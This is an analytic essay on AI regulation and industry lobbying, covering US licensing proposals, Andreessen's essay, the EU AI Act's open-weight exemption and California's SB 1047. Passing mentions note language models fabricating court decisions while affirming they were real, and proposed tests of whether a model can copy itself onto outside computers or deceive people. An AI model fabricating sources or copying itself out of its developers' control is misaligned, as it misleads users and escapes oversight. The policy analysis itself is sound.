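In September, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal published a joint framework, a one-page outline for a future bill. It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would need programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The body's staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest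 rules to limit regulatory capture. The framework also included legal liability when AI caused harm, and limits on transfers of advanced models to China and other adversaries.

The proposals differed most in what they would have done to open-weight developers.

| Proposal | Who would need permission | Effect on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Developers above a compute or ability threshold | Lighter rules below the threshold, unclear above it |
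| Marcus, May 2023 | Anyone deploying a system at very large scale | Developer could not obey a recall order |
| Microsoft, version for India | Developers of highly capable foundation models | Release for download impossible |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2023 | Developers of models like GPT-4, or for high-risk uses | No exemption for open or small developers |
| Center for AI Policy, October 2023 | Developers of advanced general-purpose models | Agency reviews what the developer will share |

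The senators' outline left out Altman's exemption for small and open developers. If OpenAI had been steering the text, either its stated wish to protect them carried little weight or it did not fight for the exemption. The provisions that would have hurt open models most came from Microsoft on one side and from Marcus and the Center for AI Policy on the other, so the details alone can't show which side was using the other.

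### Andreessen's essay

On the day the senators wrote to Meta, Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay that applied Yandle's labels to the debate over AI regulation. Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He begins by claiming that every important new technology sets off a moral panic. He allows that a panic may start with a real concern, but argues that it inflates the concern until people can't think about it clearly, and that various groups then use the panic to demand new laws.

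His Baptists are "true believers" who, he accepts, sincerely think AI could destroy humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI sellers, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He uses national Prohibition in the 1920s as his historical example rather than Yandle's Sunday-closing laws, but his argument has the same structure as Yandle's.

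Andreessen then says that some apparent Baptists are really bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to criticise AI. This stretches the term a long way, since a bootlegger's income rises when the rule passes. A researcher with a grant to study AI risk benefits financially when people worry about it, but may gain nothing from a licensing law, and could lose the grant if an agency took over the work.

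Andreessen then claims that the bootleggers win. He argues that because the Baptists are naive and the bootleggers are cynical, a reform movement ends with a protected cartel, even when the Baptists were right about the danger. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but he says the big banks took over the legislation and are now much larger.

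The banking example supports Andreessen's argument less than it seems to. Some of the largest banks' growth came before the Act, since JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual in 2008. The Act also reserved some of its strictest requirements for banks with at least $50 billion in assets, a size threshold much like the one Altman suggested for AI. Compliance may still burden small banks more than large ones, as Andreessen believes. But to show that the Act made the largest banks bigger, he would need an estimate of how they would have grown without it.

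He then turns to the risks themselves, because identifying the actors and questioning their motives "isn't sufficient". He calls the idea that AI might kill everyone a category error, because AI is mathematics and code, isn't alive, and so doesn't want anything. He also calls the fear unscientific, since its believers offer no testable hypothesis. He accepts that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but argues that most of what they might do is already illegal and that defenders can use AI too. He also argues that only a totalitarian state could stop the spread of something anyone can learn to build from free courses and papers.

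He proposes letting large companies and start-ups build AI as fast as they can, with government protection for neither and "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever". He also wants governments to work with companies to use AI for defence, and the United States to make sure that it, not China, leads the world in AI.

Andreessen also had money at stake. TIME reported that his firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. A licence requirement would have raised costs for such companies, and he stood to profit if his side won. He opposed the restriction, so he doesn't fit the definition of a bootlegger, but his interest deserves the same scrutiny as Altman's.

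He was also vague about whom he was accusing. On a podcast that July he said big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", but when Fortune (2023) asked which ones, a spokesperson for his firm declined to give examples. Without names, nobody can check whether the supposed bootleggers lobbied for anything.

### Replies that leave motives aside

One of the more useful replies comes from the scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay. Jacobs is not a Baptist, and he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. But he objects that Andreessen promises to take the arguments on their merits and then, on that question, calls the other side a cult. Jacobs also notices that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" and "infinitely helpful" early in the essay, then says a few pages later that it is only code and can't have motives. Software that can reliably behave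 in a caring way without feeling anything could presumably behave harmfully too.

That weakens the argument from category error. People worried about advanced AI need only claim that a system may pursue a result its makers did not intend, and whether the system is alive makes no difference to the person relying on it. Jacobs gives a modest example from 2023, when language models generated fictitious court decisions and text affirming that they were real.

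The complaint about testability also has an answer. Altman had given part of it three weeks before the essay appeared, when he proposed a yes-or-no test of whether a model can copy itself onto outside computers. The Center for AI Policy later asked developers to measure their models' skill at writing malware, designing bioweapons and deceiving people. None of these tests can prove that a catastrophe will happen, but regulators usually only need to know when a product has become dangerous enough to treat differently.

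Andreessen's claim that AI can't be contained is right about models that people have already downloaded, but the training of new frontier models is easier to control. Altman told the senators that only a small number of companies would have the resources to train them, and that the supply chain for AI chips gave the United States a way to set standards. An agency could therefore oversee the most advanced training runs without inspecting everyone's personal computers. This would become harder over time, because as chips and methods improve, more people can afford to train a model of any given ability, and a fixed threshold covers more and more of them.

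Existing criminal law deals well with fraud but poorly with a pandemic, because prosecution comes after the damage and deters only people who fear prison. Andreessen's other safeguard, using AI for defence, may work well in computer security, where a company can repair its software in days. It helps less if an attacker needs to succeed only once and the defender needs months to make a vaccine. The case for oversight therefore depends on how much a particular model adds to what an attacker could do without it, and in 2023 neither side had much evidence about this.

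Andreessen's warning about capture is the strongest part of the essay, and it doesn't depend on anybody's motives. Marcus had also warned at the hearing that heavy burdens could "keep out the little players", and Blumenthal had said that rules can help "the big guys get bigger". But the danger of capture doesn't by itself justify Andreessen's remedy. It is a reason to avoid rules that only large companies can afford, and a high threshold would do that, but it is no particular reason to exempt a very large company that publishes its weights.

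### What happened to licensing

Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023. In September 2024, AGORA, a database of AI policies, still listed the outline as proposed in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). No licensing law followed. A later outline from four other senators covered only the largest models, according to Senator Reed's office.

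President Biden chose a lighter measure, under which companies had to report to the government but did not need its permission. The reporting rules in his Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological. Companies had to tell the government when they were training such a model, how they were protecting its weights and how it had done in safety tests.

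By a rough calculation, the reporting threshold was 180 times the computation Meta used to train its largest LLaMA model. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or fragment of text. The model had 65 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.5 × 10^23 operations. Even Llama 3.1, the largest model Meta released in 2024, used only about 3.8 × 10^25. The rule therefore put no burden on the open models the senators had complained about. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

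The order also asked for a study of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, invited comments in February 2024 and received more than 300. Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, defended open release. OpenAI wrote that the best American AI ecosystem would include both open weights and models offered as a service, although it might have been expected to ask for limits on open release if it wanted protection from open competitors.

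The NTIA reported in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time, which was the finding open-weight developers most wanted. It also found that the evidence did not rule out a future need for restrictions, and it advised the government to monitor the risks, build the expertise to judge them and keep the option of acting later.

### Did the companies act like bootleggers?

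Licensing had both kinds of backer. OpenAI and Microsoft supported it, as did Marcus and the safety groups. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called the senators' framework "a strong and positive step", and the Center for AI Policy quoted him at the top of its own endorsement. According to the law firm Kramer Levin, witnesses at a Senate hearing that September, including one from the chip maker Nvidia, agreed that the framework was a good start. Yet the proposal failed. Its failure is consistent with Prediction 1, which is that durable rules have both kinds of backer, not that every rule with both will pass. It counts against Andreessen's claim that bootleggers win. His supporters could reply that Meta, IBM and his own firm opposed licensing, or parts of it, and that the outcome depended on which businesses pushed harder. That may well be true, but then the contest was largely between businesses,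 as in Saline County, where Walmart's money outweighed the liquor stores'.

The proposals also don't fit prediction 4, that Baptists speak in public while bootleggers stay quiet. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company with the most to gain, made the moral case himself and warned that the technology could "go quite wrong". Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies coming before Congress to "plead with us to regulate them". OpenAI had enough public standing to ask for regulation openly, so it did not need others to make the moral case for it.

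Prediction 2 concerns effort, and there is little evidence that the companies made much. Testifying and publishing a white paper take little effort for a large company, and they bring publicity and goodwill whether or not a law follows. Companies that seriously pursued a licensing law would have left other evidence, such as draft text, support for a particular bill or pressure on the committee after the hearings ended. Microsoft did the most, by endorsing the framework once it existed. OpenAI moved away from licensing. It filed its conciliatory comment on open weights in 2024 and that summer opposed California's safety bill, which did not require a licence. In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate to warn against letting ill-considered rules slow down American AI (Fortune, 2025).

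This retreat is hard to reconcile with the accusation. Open models became stronger competitors between 2023 and 2025, so a company that wanted licensing as protection from them should have wanted it more. OpenAI may never have cared much about the protection, and may have asked for licences because it believed in them or because asking made it look responsible. Another explanation, which would fit prediction 6, is that an American licence would have bound Meta but not developers in China. As Chinese open models improved, licensing would have kept out fewer of OpenAI's competitors, while OpenAI would still have had to spend money and time on it. Altman's change of tone also followed a change of president, which alone might explain it.

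## The European Union's exemption for open models

The European Union was finishing its AI Act while American senators debated licences that never became law. The Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, but exempts open-weight developers from some of those duties. Businesses and public-interest groups both wanted a looser rule here, whereas the businesses and moral advocates Andreessen described wanted a restriction. A company that profits from an exemption isn't strictly a bootlegger, but it plays the same role in the alliance.

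### What the Act asks of developers

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for developers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build products on their models, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under Article 54, a developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

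Article 53(2) exempts open-weight developers from the first two duties, and Article 54(6) exempts them from appointing a representative. They must still provide the copyright policy and the summary of training data because, as the European Commission (2025) explains, releasing a model under an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about its training data. Article 2(12) separately exempts finished AI systems under open licences, unless they fall into regulated categories such as high-risk uses, according to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025).

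An open model loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the main threshold in Biden's order. The Commission can also designate smaller models, and it must update the threshold when technology makes that necessary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

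Under Recital 104 of the EU's AI Act, transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to excuse a model that poses systemic risk. This fits the logic of the exemption, since published weights can replace some paperwork about how a model works but do nothing to find or remove a dangerous ability. The extra duties don't rule out open release, because they don't require developers to recall a released model. An open-weight developer can still test its model before release and report the incidents it hears about.

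The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with a simplifying law, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes, but the official text of 27 July shows no change to Article 51 or 53.

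### The lobbying of 2022 and 2023

The Commission's first draft, from 2021, regulated uses of AI, so it did not cover most general-purpose models. In late 2022 the Council, which represents the member governments, proposed applying some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems, including open-source ones. The Parliament's version of June 2023 instead created separate duties for "foundation models", including open-source ones, and exempted other open-source components. The three institutions then had to agree on one text.

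*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published a white paper that OpenAI had sent to E.U. officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself high-risk, and that its own safeguards were "industry-leading". It also asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if their output could pass for human work. The Parliament left the amendment out of its text. None of the requests that Perrigo describes would have burdened open models in particular. OpenAI wanted lighter treatment for general-purpose systems, which would have applied to its open competitors too.

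Other large companies also pressed for less regulation. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outside interests that year, 84 of them with industry. Meta sent governments a 134-page document that set its preferred wording beside the three institutions' drafts. Google asked negotiators to reject a special tier for advanced models. In October, Microsoft asked them to cover only the most capable models, which would have included those of its partner OpenAI but exempted most small open developers.

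The start-ups had better access to national governments. Mistral, a French company founded that spring, released open-weight models and employed Cédric O, a former digital minister, as its main lobbyist. As a minister in 2022, he had said "we need more regulation". By October 2023 he was warning that the Act, depending on its final form, "could kill Mistral", according to VentureBeat's *The EU AI Act passed but Mistral parties*. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) says his shares in the company reportedly earned him €23 million. It also counts 12 meetings in six months between the German start-up Aleph Alpha and ministers or state secretaries. Aleph Alpha wanted the law to regulate applications rather than models.

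On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy proposed a code of conduct for foundation models instead of binding rules, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported.

*Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a July 2023 position paper from EleutherAI and other open-source and research groups, argued that openness lets outsiders investigate a model's harms. Its best example was Lensa, an app that turned users' photos into sexualised images of women. Lensa used an open image model trained on a public dataset, so a reporter could search the data and find pictures that encouraged this behaviour, which would have been impossible with a closed model. The paper also argued that volunteers couldn't run a quality management system or guarantee to keep documents for ten years. EleutherAI itself, a research group that develops open language models, operated for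 nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

Two of the six signatories, Hugging Face and GitHub, were companies with a commercial interest. GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, hosts open-source projects. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* said the Act might treat such projects as if they were commercial products.

| Group | Commercial stake | Main argument | Request |
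|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Developed open-weight models | European independence | Looser rules for foundation models |
| Aleph Alpha | Developed language models | European competitiveness | Rules for applications only |
| France, Germany and Italy | Indirect, through national industry | European competitiveness | Code of conduct |
| Meta | Developed Llama | Copyright rules belonged elsewhere | Changes to dozens of articles |
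| Google and Microsoft | Sold AI services | Rules should follow risk | Narrower scope |
| OpenAI | Sold access to closed models | Its own safeguards were strong | No automatic high-risk label |
| GitHub and Hugging Face | Hosted open projects and models | Transparency, research and competition | Lighter duties for open development |
| EleutherAI, LAION, Creative Commons and Open Future | Non-profits, two of which developed models | Transparency, research and competition | Lighter duties for open development |

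In their position paper, the groups accepted that every foundation model placed on the market should have technical documentation. They also asked legislators to state that posting a model in a public repository doesn't count as placing it on the market, which would have freed many volunteer projects from any obligations. For companies that do place open models on the market, the final exemption went further than the groups had asked, because it also removed the documentation duty.

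### Who won the exemption?

On 7 December 2023, during the last round of talks, Reuters' *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation* (2023) described a leaked compromise that might exempt open models. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reported the same day that the compromise also contained the 10^25 threshold. VentureBeat concluded that Mistral's lobbying seemed to have worked.

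The recorded requests only partly support that conclusion. Mistral and its allies asked for fewer rules on all foundation models, open or closed. The Parliament had begun exempting open-source components before Mistral had done much lobbying. A staff member of the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, claims in the forum discussion *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules* to have been "responsible for creating" the exemption while working for the EU. Mistral may still have helped to extend it to foundation models. Castro (2024) writes in *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* that policymakers worried about open source because many of Europe's more successful AI start-ups had released open models.

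In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. The two companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Corporate Europe Observatory relayed a journalist's report that big technology companies had lobbied less late in the AI Act negotiations because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to investigate whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. The overlap is a good reason to discount Mistral's talk of European independence, but it doesn't show that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying.

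### How far a developer will open a model

An exemption can also change what developers release. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) model the choice of what to release as a game in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. A "generalist" develops a base model with performance α₀, and a "specialist" adapts it to a particular field, raising its performance to α₁. The two share revenue equal to α₁.

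The regulator first announces an openness threshold θ and a penalty p for falling short of it. Under the AI Act, p corresponds to the cost of the duties that an exempt developer escapes. The players then bargain over δ, the generalist's share of the revenue from a closed model. Next, the generalist chooses how open to be, a number ω from 0 (closed) to 1 (everything public, with no limits on use). The specialist moves last and decides how much to improve the model, which costs less if the model is more open. The generalist's payoff is:

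(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − c(1 − ω)α₁ − p

Here ε is the reputation the generalist gains from openness, and c is the cost of running the model. Opening the model further means giving up revenue and spending more on documentation and release, but it moves running costs to users. The last term, p, vanishes once ω reaches θ. The generalist therefore breaks even between staying closed and opening to the threshold when:

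p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

If the penalty is below this break-even level, the generalist keeps the model closed and pays it. Suppose the players split revenue equally, α₀ and α₁ are both 1, ε is 0.1 and c is 0.01. The break-even penalty is then 1.39 times the threshold θ. With a lenient threshold of 0.2, the generalist would open the model if the duties cost more than about 28% of the players' joint revenue. With a threshold of 0.8, the duties would have to cost about 111% of joint revenue, and the generalist would leave the market before the cost got that high.

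Qiu and colleagues find three kinds of outcome. If the penalty is too low for the threshold, regulation is wasteful because the generalist pays the penalty and doesn't make its model more open. If the base model is weak, the right combination of penalty and threshold can leave both companies better off, since the specialist improves the more open model enough to raise their joint revenue. If the base model is strong, regulation can still make it more open, but the specialist gains at the generalist's expense.

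In the last two cases the generalist sets ω exactly equal to θ. A developer that opens its model for the sake of the exemption will publish what the exemption requires and keep the rest private. The Act requires weights, information about the model's architecture and instructions for use, but not the training data. Yet the reporter was able to explain Lensa's behaviour because the training data was public. The groups' best argument was for a kind of openness that the exemption doesn't require. Under Singapore's framework, which Qiu and colleagues cite for comparison, an open-source model should come with all the data and code needed to retrain it.

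The exemption may also change few decisions about whether to open a model. In the model, a developer with a stronger product needs a larger reward to open it, but the Act offers no documentation relief to models with systemic risk. Developers of weaker models sometimes partly open them even without regulation, especially when they value the reputation this brings. The analysis leaves out competition between generalists and any danger from the AI models, so it can't show whether more openness is good for the public.

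### Whom the details favour

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the exemption strictly. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires separate permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have set such a limit at 700 million monthly users. Its largest Llama 3.1 model was also well above the systemic-risk threshold. Either fact disqualified that model from the exemption, despite Meta's 134 pages of suggestions.

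Mistral did better, though mainly because of the threshold. In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that only GPT-4 was above it, and Mistral's chief executive called the Act "perfectly manageable". The guidelines let an exempt developer sell premium versions alongside a free model, which suits a company like Mistral. But in *France's Mistral takes victory lap* (2023), Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said that Mistral's latest release probably had too little documentation to qualify. The company then made what Bourgeot, in *Mistral AI in Microsoft's Orbit*, calls a "proprietary U-turn". The relief from having to appoint a representative benefits only developers outside Europe, which is odd for a rule designed for European champions. The evidence for prediction 3, that firms favour details that burden rivals, is mixed at best.

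The reverse of prediction 5 is that an attempt to loosen regulation usually fails if it has only one kind of backer. Microsoft and the open-source groups both objected to compulsory outside experts, and the Commission's list of duties doesn't require them. Google, Microsoft and Meta also wanted to remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training material. The open-source groups had accepted that duty, and a version of it survived, even for open models. This contrast fits the prediction well, but it involves only two requests, and publishers and record companies had a financial interest in keeping the disclosure duty.

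The exemption had commercial and moral backers and survived the 2026 revision, as prediction 1 would suggest, though fines have been possible only since August 2026. The firms lobbied hard, in line with prediction 2, but mostly for weaker rules in general. Prediction 4, about who makes the case in public, fails because Mistral and three governments argued openly for European industry, much as Bush did for steel. Prediction 6 remains untested because Mistral still benefited from the threshold when it closed some of its models.

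Andreessen's essay makes the bootlegger charge only against supporters of regulation, but in Europe people who wanted stricter rules made a similar charge. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo that OpenAI and other large companies used public benefit to "mask their financial interest", and Corporate Europe Observatory called the talk of European champions a "pretense". Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, warn more generally that technology giants can use openness to entrench their power. Anyone who treats Microsoft's support for licensing as a reason to doubt licensing should treat Mistral's lobbying for the exemption the same way.

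## State laws on frontier models, from California's vetoed bill to the laws that passed

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener proposed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to test and secure them, and held the developers responsible for catastrophic harm. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and the state Senate approved it by 32 votes to 1 in May. The closed-model companies OpenAI and Google both wrote letters opposing it, though they could easily have written in support if they wanted regulation to protect them from open competitors.

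This makes SB 1047 the case that least fits the accusation that safety laws serve large AI companies. Some critics had suggested that technology giants drafted the bill. Wiener replied at a public event that the giants had "not been cheerleading for this bill, to put it mildly," as quoted in Transformer's *Wiener*.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations, the same number as in Biden's order, and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that computation. The bill was therefore aimed at the next generation of models.

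The dollar floor would have given small developers lasting protection. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the threshold in operations, but it could not have lowered the $100 million floor. If computation costs $1 per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations costs exactly $100 million. If the price halves, a developer can use 2 × 10^26 operations before reaching the floor. Under a threshold in operations alone, like the one Altman had suggested to the Senate, falling prices would bring more and more small firms under regulation.

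Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, prepare to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not have released the model. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who used enough computation to train a covered model.

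The attorney general could have sought penalties if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill capped these penalties at 10% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model with $100 million of training computation, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million, in addition to damages. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared the developer's safety protocol with those of companies that made similarly powerful models.

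The shutdown duty worried open-source developers most, because developers cannot switch off copies on other people's machines. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that an early version would hold developers liable for uses they could not control. In June the Assembly committee narrowed the duty to exclude copies outside the developer's control, and explained that a company could build the switch into its hardware instead of the model. The final bill kept that limit, so Meta could have complied by having a way to turn off its own servers.

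### Responsibility for modified copies

The bill was harder on open developers in how it treated models that other people had modified. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, and it can remove safeguards. Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become its developer only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the company that trained the original model would have remained responsible for the risk.

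The Assembly committee doubted that any company could meet such a duty. It cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. An outsider could therefore noticeably change a model with a tiny fraction of the computation that would transfer responsibility.

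A closed developer that offers fine-tuning does it on its own servers, where it can inspect the data and refuse customers. An open-weight developer can only test before release how easily others could make the model dangerous. If the model was easy to make dangerous, the bill's ban on unreasonable risk might have forced the developer to keep the weights private. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and objected that no benchmarks existed for the tests the bill required.

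On the other side, the commentator thezvi argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that ending a developer's responsibility once someone fine-tunes the model, even slightly, would leave open models almost unregulated. A developer could satisfy the law with safeguards that anyone can remove in an afternoon. The dispute is about who should bear a risk that the developer creates but can't control afterwards, and both answers have drawbacks.

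Wiener accepted more amendments in August 2024. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained them on behalf of one of the sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund:

- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no duties, and no agency could change that figure.
- A person who fine-tuned an open model would not have to count computation that others had already spent on it.
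- The original developer would answer for a harm only if its model had caused or materially enabled it.
- Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, where earlier drafts had demanded "reasonable assurance".

The first two changes protected people who build on open models. Companies that release open models gained only from the last two, which applied equally to closed developers. The final definition of a modified copy was also poorly drafted. It included lightly fine-tuned models only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which, read literally, leaves out the cheap changes that had caused concern. But developers would still have had to test for the effects of later modifications, so the bill would still have discouraged open release. *SB 1047 is Amended*, a critic's article in Hyperdimensional, called the result "a kind of purgatory for open models".

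### Who was for it and who was against

The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) described many of the supporters and opponents of California's vetoed bill. The two sides didn't divide neatly into closed and open companies.

| Group | Commercial stake | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sold access to closed models | Opposed |
| Google | Sold AI models and cloud computing | Opposed |
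| Meta | Released the Llama models | Opposed |
| Microsoft | Sold OpenAI's models and cloud computing | No declared position |
| Anthropic | Sold access to closed models | Asked for changes, then cautiously favourable |
| Y Combinator, over 130 founders, and partners at Andreessen Horowitz | Owned or invested in smaller firms | Opposed |
| Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI | Built or hosted open software and models | Warned of serious harm to open source |
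| Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action | Advocacy groups with no models to sell | Sponsored the bill |
| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | Leading AI researchers | Supported |

OpenAI (2024) argued mainly about jurisdiction. In its letter to Wiener, it supported the aim of safe development but said that weapons risks were a matter of national security, which federal agencies understood better than a state attorney general. It also wanted the federal government to decide the balance between open and closed models. This is consistent with Altman's request for a federal agency a year earlier, though OpenAI was now opposing a state bill in favour of federal rules that Congress had not yet written.

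Smaller firms feared instead that Meta would stop releasing its best models. Almost none of these firms would train a model that cost $100 million, but many built products on open ones. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that Chinese open models would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. Chinese open models later took the lead even though the bill failed.

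Elected Democrats were divided too. Representative Zoe Lofgren noted in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that Meta had recently withheld some advanced models from Europe, and she warned that companies might do the same to California.

Anthropic was the exception among the large closed developers. KQED described it as the first big generative AI company to signal publicly that it would work with Wiener. In July it offered to support the bill if he amended it. By 21 August he had adopted many of its suggestions, and Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, though it was not certain. It still disliked the short deadline for reporting incidents, the requirement that cloud companies check their customers, and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred.

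Parts of Anthropic's letter do read like a bootlegger's. It noted that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had safety protocols and that some companies did not. Meta, the main American open-weight developer, was one of the companies that did not. The letter also praised the link between a company's liability and the quality of its protocol. If a court compared protocols, a late starter would look negligent beside a company that had invested heavily in its own. No other statement by a closed-model company about SB 1047 comes as close to supporting prediction 3, that firms favour details that burden rivals.

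Anthropic also asked Wiener to drop a proposed state division and limit enforcement before harm occurred, but both changes would have helped Meta as much as Anthropic. Anthropic would also have been subject to the law itself, with less revenue than Google or Meta to cover the cost of complying.

### Two readings of the opposition

The simplest reading of SB 1047 is that it refutes the bootlegger accusation. Open developers regarded Wiener's proposed safety rules as a serious threat, and two of the three largest closed developers tried to block them.

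A defender of Yandle can reply that his model predicts a business will back only rules that cost its rivals more than itself. SB 1047 exempted small firms and put the whole burden on a few large developers, so on this reading those developers' opposition confirms the model's prediction.

The reply is fair, but it needs an estimate of costs to support it. As an invented example, suppose testing and audits would have cost OpenAI $15 million a year. If OpenAI kept 30 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it would need $50 million in new sales to break even, a small amount for a company with billions in revenue. It could easily have gained that much if it had expected the bill to keep Meta's next models off the market. Its opposition suggests that it didn't expect this, or that it worried more about lawsuits and stricter rules later than about competition from open models. In either case, it wasn't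 seeking the protection that its critics say it wanted.

The second reading also has difficulty explaining the other participants' positions. Exempt start-ups should have welcomed a law that would have burdened only their largest competitors, yet many fought it. Their dependence on open models explains their opposition well enough, but that explanation has to be added after seeing which side they took. Anthropic's position is harder to explain. It sold the same kind of product as OpenAI, already had the same kind of safety protocol and would have faced the same duties, yet the two companies reached nearly opposite conclusions. Financial stakes alone can't account for the difference. Anthropic's leaders may have believed more strongly in the danger, or they may have wanted a reputation for caution.

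So the reply can defend Yandle's model but not Andreessen's use of it, because if the model predicts that large developers will oppose a law like SB 1047, those developers were not the bootleggers behind it.

SB 1047's opponents looked more like Yandle's alliance than its supporters did. Investors and large companies fought the bill alongside groups that defended open research as a public good. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote to Newsom asking him to consider the "serious harms" to the open-source ecosystem. The supporters included well-known scientists, advocacy groups and former employees of AI companies, but their only large commercial allies were Anthropic, which hedged, and Elon Musk, who owned an AI company and said the state should probably pass the bill. The bill's failure fits prediction 5, that a rule with only one kind of backer usually fails. But both houses had passed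 it without much business support, and it failed because one person, Newsom, vetoed it.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model, so a large system would face strict standards even for basic functions while a smaller one making decisions in a hospital would face none. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

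In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and said a California-only law might well be justified. He did not complain about open-source models, although opponents had made them a central issue.

The governor's first objection was that the bill left out small developers, whereas the start-ups had feared that it would reach them. If he had meant this seriously, he would have asked for a broader law. Exactly a year later, he signed a law that again covered only the largest models.

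### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed SB 1047. In its June 2025 report, the group favoured transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, to follow the report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

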